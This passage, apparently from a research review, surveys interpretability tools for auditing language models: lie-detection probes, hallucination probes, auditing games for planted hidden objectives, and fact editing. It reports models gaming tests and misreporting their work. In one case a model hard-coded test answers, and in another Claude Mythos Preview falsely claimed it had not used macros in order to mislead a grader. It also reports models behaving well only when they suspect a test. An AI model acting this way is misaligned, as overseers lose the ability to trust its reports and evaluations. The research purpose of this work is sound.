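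Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested detectors on two further groups of lies. For the first, they used 64 prompts to tell 31 open models to lie about trivia questions. For the second, they fine-tuned 13 models to hide a behavior or belief. One of these models treats its user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". But if the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it denies having any information.

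They compared the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with two detectors that use follow-up questions. For their own probe, they ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activations at its yes or no. The other detector relies on a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. In the table below, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

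| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three detectors got much worse on the trained lies. For the two probes, the threshold was part of the problem, since an AUROC of 0.75 means they still partly separated lies from honest answers. The Goldowsky-Dill probe also did no better than chance when a prompt made an ordinary model hide the user's gender, so it fails on this type of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in the same test, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

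Detectors were better at identifying prompted lies in more capable models. This is encouraging because stronger models might have been better at hiding lies, but none of these models had an incentive to evade the detector. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors might be useful alongside other auditing tools, including searches for a model's hidden goals, but cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

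One response is to use a different detector for each type of deception instead of a universal one. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best single probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type would have improved it by 0.108. They made that choice with hindsight, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that the gain is achievable if the type is known in advance. When Cooney and colleagues used the more varied training data from the same research group, typical accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

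### Why it is hard to know when a model is lying

These results depend on correctly labeled lies. Smith and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to progress is a lack of examples of strategic deception that researchers can label with confidence. Researchers can usually tell whether a statement is true, but they don't know whether the model believed it or why the model made it.

Some apparent lies may be reflexes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can test this by changing the prompt so that a wrong answer would no longer fool her, then checking whether the model still gives one.

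Other apparent lies may be role-play. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty, tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own upright posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models about the MASK prompts, the larger and newer models called most of the prompts implausible as real instructions. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher.

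A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the characters from MASK. If Gemini now believes that it is Qwen, a detector that classifies the claim as honest is correct, but a test that labels the claim a lie will count the result as a missed lie.

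Cooney and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training models that reason in writing before they answer. They discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They then checked whether the belief affected new tasks, such as translations where grammar depends on the user's gender. Their two base models acted on the intended gender in 60% and 78% of these cases. This is better evidence than most earlier test models offer, though some of the remaining answers may not have required the belief.

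This solution limits the test to lies that researchers already had some way to detect, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. When Cooney and colleagues gave the written reasoning to another AI model, it identified the trained lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, far better than any probe. They warn that this is partly because they had selected for beliefs that appear in the reasoning. A future model might deceive without writing down its plan, and a test built this way could not show whether a detector would detect the lie.

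Lie-detection datasets can also get plain facts wrong. The hazardous questions in Liars' Bench come from the WMDP collection. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety refusals check the answers, and they estimate from this and their own spot checks that roughly a third of the questions may have a wrong or ambiguous answer. In a dataset that labels a model as lying when it gives a wrong answer under pressure, the checking model disagreed with the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies, so some of those responses could have been honest and correct.

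Even if the labeling problem were solved, different lies might have nothing in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored responses, some of them deceptive. A probe trained on some of the deceptive entries could not find the others, because nothing internal would connect them. Real models aren't generally like this, but memorized facts come close, so a falsehood memorized as one more arbitrary association might look like any other fact. Deception that involves planning seems a better target, because the model has to represent more about the situation, such as what the other person believes.

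### Features for known and unknown names

Research on factual recall helps most clearly with detecting when a model doesn't know something. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that indicate whether a model recognizes a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

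They used existing sparse autoencoders and recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. The score of a candidate "known" feature was

share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

and the score of an "unknown" feature was the reverse. To find general features, they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four kinds of name. The best were in the middle layers. One of them is active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another on the made-up player Wilson Brown and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*.

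Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model uses these features. They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally declined to answer. Turning up the "unknown" feature made it decline almost every time, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up the "known" feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in larger models. The autoencoders had been trained on the version of Gemma without chat training, so chat training apparently repurposed a signal that was already there.

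The features also affect the attention heads that carry out the last step of recall. These heads attend more to known names. Turning up the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names, which would make it harder for the model to retrieve what it had looked up. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for whether a name is known in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report that both studies linked such features causally to whether the model answers or abstains.

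This is a fairly good case of transfer. Ferrando and colleagues knew from earlier studies of recall to look at the last token of the name and which attention heads to examine, and they found a similar sequence of steps in Gemma. Without those studies, they might still have found the features by searching every position, but explaining what the features do would have been harder. They did not need to know how the early layers look up a fact, which Nanda's earlier team had failed to explain.

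However, a model may recognize a player's name but be unable to recall when he was born. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for features that predict wrong answers when the model does answer. The best feature in a small Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.732. It also responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

### Invented names in long answers

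Obeso and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Gemma study, turned to the more practical problem of flagging invented details (hallucinations) as a model produces them. In a long answer about medicine or law, a model may mix real names, dates and citations with invented ones.

Researchers asked models for detailed answers to thousands of questions and had Claude search the web to check each name, date and citation. They used the results as labels to train a linear probe, and a stronger version that also makes small changes to the model's weights. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and the stronger version 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a method that generates several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The probes also worked on mathematical problems, which suggests they respond to more than invented names.

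The results are still too weak for high-stakes use. When the stronger probe is allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the genuine items, it catches about 70% of the invented ones. Stopping the model whenever the probe's score was too high made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations by a worthwhile amount meant losing about half of the correct answers. The labels are imperfect too. In a test with planted errors, the checking process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes replacing linear probes with small neural networks, on the grounds that linear probes miss more complex patterns.

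These probes depend less on recall research than the features in Gemma do. Obeso and colleagues trained them on activations near the end of the model, using labels to learn what to look for. They found that a probe on one model could detect hallucinations in another model's text almost as well as in text from the model it was trained on. The probe must therefore respond to more than the ignorance of the model that wrote the text, because it has no access to that model's activations.

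Obeso and colleagues also note that their method is not designed for false claims that connect two real things, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." Both names are real, so a feature for known names would presumably be active on both, whatever the model's reason for making the claim.

### When the lie is about knowledge itself

Evidence about what a model knows is most useful when the model denies knowing something. "I do not know the answer" is false only if the model does know it, and a reader can't tell that from the words alone. An AI judge that reads transcripts was the best detector overall on Liars' Bench, but it could not detect these lies.

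Al Zami and colleagues built a probe for this case without using any lies. Claude wrote 60 questions that a large model could certainly answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer. They put the same denial after every question, as if the model had written it. They then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. The resulting direction should indicate whether the model is denying something it knows.

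They tested it on answers from Liars' Bench with identical or nearly identical wording, some honest and some not. To check that the result was not luck, they compared it with 1,000 random directions:

| Model | AUROC of the knowledge direction | AUROC exceeded by only 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
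| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction clearly worked on two models and barely on a third. It failed on Gemma, although that test had only 34 lies. Directions based on having the model play honest and deceptive characters mostly detected wording rather than lying. One flagged 88% of Llama's lies about the hazardous questions, but also 95% of its honest denials.

The positive results call for some caution. The false and honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect what the questions were about. On Llama, an ordinary deception probe in the same layer did about as well. The direction also does badly on some other kinds of lie. For example, when researchers had told Gemma to lie, the direction's AUROC was 0.277, well below chance.

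Even a perfect version of this detector would show only that the model knew the answer. A model that says it doesn't know how to grow a pathogen may be trying to mislead the user, or training may have taught it to refuse such requests in those words. Smith and colleagues observe that models sometimes deny abilities they clearly show in other contexts, and consider it an open question whether the models are aware of this.

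## Finding hidden objectives

A lie detector can only catch false statements, and a model with a hidden objective may never make one. Suppose a model keeps adding chocolate to recipes. Each recipe may be good, so only someone who reads many of them will notice the pattern. Even then, the pattern doesn't reveal its cause. The training text may have been full of desserts, or the model may have learned that chocolate earns high scores in training.

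Hidden objectives are harder to find than facts. Researchers who look for "Paris" in a model's activations already know it is the right answer, and they know to look at the last token of the subject's name. They have no reference for checking a model's objectives, and may not know whether it has a hidden one. An objective could also influence any part of any response.

A model's objective might be a single feature that many circuits use, or many separate habits that happen to serve the same end. In the second case, no feature would correspond to the objective, and an auditor would have to infer it from the habits.

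### A secret that is itself a fact

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied a case halfway between facts and objectives. They trained three kinds of model to use knowledge that the models deny having. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without using the word. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but won't reveal the instruction. The third gives advice that suits a user of one gender, then denies knowing the user's gender. Its training text never stated the gender, so the model had to infer it.

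A smaller model acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it one guess, or five for the encoded instruction. They then measured how much various tools improved its success rate.

Prefilling was among the most effective tools. The researchers wrote the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. A variant in which the model writes the user's next message also worked well. With these tools, the auditor found the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. Prefilling comes from research on jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's refusals, and not from the study of recall or the search for complete lists of features.

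Cywiński and colleagues also looked for the secrets in the models' activations. One tool was the logit lens, the conversion of vectors into words that Geva and colleagues had used on "Iron Man". It dates from a 2020 blog post, so research on recall adopted it rather than invented it. The other main tool was a sparse autoencoder. To pick out informative features, the researchers gave each one the score

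average activation at the chosen tokens × log(1 / share of all text on which the feature is active)

so that features active almost everywhere scored low.

Both tools usually helped the auditor when the model was answering ordinary questions. Lists of words helped more than descriptions of features, perhaps because each secret was something specific that a word could name. The tools gave almost no help on the original model, which had no secret, so the useful signal came from the secret.

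When the auditor asked about the secret directly, reading activations helped less than prefilling. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the activations contain no trace of it to read. Ordinary facts seem easier in this respect, since Pythia looked up an athlete's sport whether or not the prompt asked about it. To read a secret, an auditor may first have to find a prompt that makes the model use it.

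Almost no method uncovered the secret word when the auditor asked directly. Reading activations had looked much more effective on this model in an earlier draft, because the researchers had trained it on little besides the secret, which biased its activations toward the word. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. As with the sleeper agents, planting something in a model can make that thing unusually easy to detect.

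### The auditing game

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate each response. Its predictions contain errors, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to exploit such errors and challenged other researchers to discover this objective.

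In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe training a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages. In the first, the training text included invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 preferences. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, they trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

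Four teams investigated the model without knowing what objective Marks's team had planted in it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. This is encouraging, but each team can investigate the model only once, so the result can't establish which tools matter.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore had AI agents play the same game repeatedly. Each agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Agents working alone won 13% of the time and often failed because they fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers describe interpretability tools and searches of the training data as key to winning. But they had also used this game to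 develop the agents, so the success rate may be too high.

It is less clear what the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) added beyond searching the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Bricken's agents could win with an SAE trained on the same text as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. Some of the text that most strongly activated the first SAE's features revealed the answer, so that SAE may have worked mainly as an elaborate search engine.

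Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the game with newer agents and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained only on general text. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but apparently none for the idea that reward models are biased. An agent could therefore identify one of the model's habits without finding what linked it to the others. SAEs come from the effort to list all of a model's features, and gaps like this one could defeat enumerative safety.

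Agents that could search only the text from the first stage did well. They searched for terms like "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. Agents that could also search the data from the second stage did worse, because they assumed the problem had arisen there. The search was this easy only because the game's designers had written documents describing the objective. A developer is unlikely to find such a document about an objective that a model acquired by accident.

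The objective in this game depends heavily on stored factual claims, even though the claims are false. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model had learned that its habits exploited errors in reward models. None of the tools that helped with this explains how the model stores or retrieves what it learned about the 52 preferences. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model.

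### Comparing tools on 56 models

Any conclusion from a single model may reflect how its makers trained it, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviors. The 14 behaviors include flattering every user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The team planted each behavior using either example conversations or documents describing it, and combined each method with two ways of training the model not to confess.

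Their auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it made ten guesses and won if any was right. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and the researchers tested the effect of adding one more tool. They call a tool black-box if it works only through the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box if it reads or changes the model's activations.

The agent ran 16 times for each model and tool. These are some of the average results over all the models:

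| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| No added tool | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of replying in a conversation. The helper model writes many different openings for the model to continue and gives the agent all the continuations. This method was especially effective on models that had learned their behavior from documents, since it gets them to produce text like those documents.

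The white-box tools included SAEs, the logit lens, steering and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). On average, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations with the same weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

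This is fairly strong evidence against relying on white-box tools in an audit, but the result depends on how the tools were engineered as well as on what can be learned from activations compared with inputs and outputs. The best black-box tools were no better than chat until they had a helper. White-box tools might also improve with more engineering, although the researchers had already built several filters to make the output of the SAEs and activation oracles easier to use.

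SAEs did help with one model, which criticized AI regulations whenever users brought up specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 attempts. With an SAE, features for AI governance and for criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. But the complete list of features wasn't necessary, since the agent succeeded in 14 attempts with an activation oracle and in 15 with either prefilling or text completion, if it had a helper.

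The agent also failed to use good evidence. Another model, given impossible programming problems, hid that it couldn't solve them by writing code that gave the expected answers only to the test cases. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A feature for programming contests doesn't reveal an objective in the way that finding "Paris" at "Tower" would answer a question about the tower. The auditor still has to think of a hypothesis that explains why the feature is active.

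Steering toward honesty caused a different problem. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a future model that acquired its objective naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that all their models may be unusually easy to audit, because fine-tuning on one narrow behavior tends to change a small, interpretable part of a model's representations.

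Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit procedure as a whole. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag either of two benign ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so this task was much easier than the auditing game.

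### A model that recognizes tests

A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety that a company publishes when it releases the model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release.

One test used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. In one, it could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window, when the system would not log deletions. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the scenarios, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. But in more than 80% of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 said that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it suspected a test, its score would be a poor guide to its behavior in real use.

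The auditors trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared the features active near the start of the later training stages with those active at the end. On tests of misbehavior, the ten features whose activity had increased most included several for fake or fictional material. This matched a change already visible in the model's responses, which mentioned tests more often as training went on.

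The auditors next used steering to suppress the model's recognition of tests. They tried 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. The other four came from pairs of short texts. For one, they subtracted the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. With the most effective direction, misbehavior rose to 8 or 9%, while most directions produced 5% or less and some produced none. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misbehavior.

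The 8% figure is the highest of 14 results, each based on 100 scenarios, so it shouldn't be treated as the model's true rate, nor should 0% be dismissed as an illusion. A model that misbehaves in 8 of 100 scenarios could plausibly have an underlying rate of anywhere from about 4% to 15%. That range includes Sonnet 4's 11%, so we can't tell from this test alone whether the steered model was any better than its predecessor.

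Other tests suggest that much of the improvement was real. In a test of research sabotage, steering raised misbehavior from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4 without steering. In a test involving financial crimes, misbehavior stayed at zero even with steering. Anthropic concludes that recognizing tests explains some but not all of the improvement.

When steered, the model misbehaved mostly by following harmful instructions or suggestions, rather than by pursuing a goal of its own. The comparison of features over training also showed no increase in any feature related to deception or secrecy. The audit therefore found no hidden objective, but it did find a weakness in the tests researchers use to look for one.

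The SAE helped the auditors notice which features had changed, so the push for complete feature lists deserves some credit. But there is little sign that the SAE was needed for the steering. To steer the model into deleting the incriminating files, the auditors used a direction from a pair of short texts. In longer audits, two directions stood out for causing several kinds of bad behavior, one from the SAE and the other from a pair of texts. Steering with text pairs came from neither the study of recall nor the search for complete feature lists.

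The results also suggest that different signs of a test activate some shared features, rather than each having only its own entry in the model's memory. A few general features became more active across several tests with different scenarios, and suppressing any one of them reduced the model's remarks about tests. Researchers may therefore be able to monitor these features without knowing all the cues. But the features had very different effects on misbehavior, so the model probably doesn't represent "this is a test" in just one way.

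### Turning activations into sentences

Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens describe an activation with a list of features or words. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes it in sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector **h** and writes a short text *z*. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to recover the vector. The researchers train both to minimize the average of

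‖**h** − R(*z*)‖²

where R(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt. They report quality as the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖**h** − R(*z*)‖²) / (average of ‖**h** − **m**‖²)

where **m** is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed **m** would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score improved. The researchers largely avoided this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries written by Claude. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French. None of these changes lowered the score much, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning.

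The explanations still contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA might name a source that the text never mentions. Claims about general themes and claims that recur over several neighboring tokens are more reliable. But the researchers could only check claims about the text, and claims about what the model is thinking may be wrong in other ways.

The researchers therefore also tested whether editing an explanation changed the model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme that it apparently planned to end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

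NLAs were more useful than SAEs in the auditing game. Agents using NLAs could discover the model's objective without seeing any of its training data. The researchers had not reliably observed this with earlier tools. A typical agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and read an explanation that described this as an example of a known bias in reward models. Some explanations named the invented Oxford study, although the researchers hadn't trained the NLA on documents about it.

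The verbalizer began as a copy of the model that had learned about the study, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own memory rather than from the activation. That possibility is not a problem for an auditor who only wants to uncover the secret, but it makes the explanation weaker evidence of what the model was processing at that moment.

The result also depends on the layer. The output of an NLA just before the middle of the model revealed the link to reward models, while the output of one two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual preferences but not the link. The researchers had also changed their grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable, but it made it easier for agents with NLAs to win.

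Anthropic has used NLAs to audit its models before release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA indicated that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

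They also used NLAs to check whether Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested without saying so. On 10 of 16 tests, the NLA flagged recognition in more than 5% of responses, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. That threshold is low, since the NLA also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing tests. Changing how test-like the prompts were gave better evidence. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the NLA flagged recognition less often or about as often. Steering the model toward or away from recognizing tests also changed how often the NLA flagged it, in the expected direction.

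In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an NLA found something closer to a hidden aim. The instructions for one task forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. According to the NLA's output, the model was thinking about how a grader would score the task and treating the line as a way to mislead the grader. It wrote none of this in its response. The false line was visible without interpretability, but the NLA's output suggested a motive for it. This was one instance during training, so it isn't evidence that the model pursued such an objective everywhere.

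Feature lists have also contributed to these audits. *Section 4b*, an outside reader's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes an automated system that monitored samples of the model's behavior during training. The system used SAE features for concepts such as deception and exploiting the reward.

NLAs draw on two ideas, neither of which came from research on factual recall. Like SAEs, they learn to reconstruct activations, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. The idea of having a language model describe activations in words comes from separate work, including activation oracles.

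### What a model is ready to put into words

Some representations may matter more to an auditor than others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) identify the representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. They call these the J-space, after the Jacobian lens, the method they use to find them.

According to Anthropic, once "France" is in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. But recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

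This somewhat supports the hope that researchers can leave fact lookup unexplained. If a model has to bring an objective into its J-space to plan, auditors could look for the objective there without knowing how the earlier layers retrieved any facts involved. Searching the J-space would help less if the objective is made up of habits. A model may need no more deliberation to add chocolate to a recipe or flatter a user than to use correct grammar, so an auditor who watched only the J-space could miss these habits.

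## Dangerous knowledge: finding, removing and monitoring it

Dangerous knowledge is easier to specify than a hidden objective, which an auditor may suspect without knowing what it is. Researchers can name the subjects that worry them, such as biological weapons. They are also looking for stored information, which makes this the safety task closest to factual recall. The task involves finding out what a model knows, removing dangerous knowledge, and noticing when the model uses it. Removal seems the most likely of these to require localization, since it is hard to see how anyone could delete a fact without knowing which weights store it.

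### Finding out what a model knows

Researchers mostly find out what a model knows by asking it questions. The standard test for biology is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are harmless in themselves, but someone planning an attack would need related knowledge, so researchers use the test as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

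Scores on this test can mislead, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gives 46% accuracy (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). The researchers stopped training their own models when the models scored about 50%, so the raw score barely distinguishes knowledge of biology from a trick that ignores the question. They used two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which had 1,076 questions, they hid the list of options from the model. They measured how well it predicted the words of each answer separately, so that it could not compare the answers.

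An attacker also needs practical skills that the questions don't test, so a high score does not make a model dangerous. A model may also score low on facts it still knows, because it refuses to answer, denies knowing, or fails to produce the fact in that format. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) checked for such hidden knowledge in two ways. It retrained a model on half of a set of unrelated facts that the model seemed to have lost, then tested whether the other half came back. Because the facts were unrelated, relearning one half should not restore the other if the model had really lost it. It also trained a probe on facts the model still knew and applied it to those the model seemed to have lost.

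None of these methods requires localization. A probe has to read some layer, but researchers can try them all. The methods miss any knowledge that nobody thought to ask about. This is less of a problem for dangerous knowledge than for hidden triggers, because experts on biological weapons can say which knowledge matters.

### Overwriting a fact

After their work on causal tracing, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing facts in a model. They wanted to test their hypothesis that the middle MLP layers act as a memory. If it was right, they should be able to write a new fact into one of those layers. In one edit, they changed GPT-2 so that it treated the physicist Pierre Curie as a specialist in medicine.

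An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first turns the layer's input into neuron activations, and the second, **W**, turns those activations into the layer's output. ROME treats the activations as a key **k** for the subject and the output as a value **v**, as in a Hebbian memory. The edit has three steps.

1. To find the key, the researchers run the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Pierre Curie" and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name.
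2. To find the value, they search for an output vector that makes the model as likely as possible to continue "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Pierre Curie is a", so that the rest of what it knows about him survives.
3. They then replace **W** with

**W** + **Λ**(C⁻¹**k**)ᵀ, where **Λ** = (**v** − **Wk**) / ((C⁻¹**k**)ᵀ**k**)

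Multiplying the new matrix by **k** gives exactly **v**. The matrix C records how keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text, and including its inverse minimizes the change's effect on other stored facts.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements they compiled. The table shows results for 7,500 edits to the largest GPT-2 model. The first two columns show how often the model preferred the new false answer to the true one. The last column shows how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects, which the edit was not supposed to affect.

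| | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After the edit to the model's information about Curie, the model described him as working with the physician Joseph Lister, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. Fine-tuning changed the answers about similar subjects far more often than this kind of editing did.

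ROME is a tool for studying memory, not meant for removing knowledge on a large scale. It changes one fact at a time and in only one direction, so editing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". But edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where causal tracing had found the strongest effects on average. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had understood where and how the model stores facts.

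### Tracing does not predict where to edit

That agreement was between averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether it also holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and tried editing it at nine different layers. If tracing reveals where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is strongest. They measured the success of an edit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

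(P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the new answer.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful when tracing effects were stronger (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

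ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five versions of the task. On average, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to that. Tracing was also of little use in the version closest to removing dangerous knowledge, which was to erase a fact by making the true answer less likely without supplying a new one.

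Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers contribute, because each layer adds to a running sum. A fact could be stored in many places, even if the model uses only some of them. On this view, tracing shows where information is carried during a computation, but not where to intervene. They do not conclude that localization is worthless, and they think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point. They tested only short English prompts on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

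### Removing a fact at the lookup step

Overriding a fact can leave the original in the model. If GPT-2 answers "medicine" because one edited layer outweighs the others, those other layers may still be adding "physics", and a differently worded question might produce the old answer. Guo and colleagues tested whether the location of an edit affects how much of the old fact survives.

They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and the list of athletes from the Google DeepMind study of factual recall. They picked 16 or 64 athletes and fine-tuned each model to give the wrong sport for them. The training also included other facts and ordinary text, so that the model would not lose its other knowledge. The researchers compared three ways of choosing which weights to change:

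- the components that causal tracing or a similar method ranked as most important for the output
- the same number of weights in the MLP layers that perform fact lookup
- all the weights in the model

To find the lookup layers, they trained probes at every layer to predict each athlete's sport, then chose the layers over which accuracy rose fastest.

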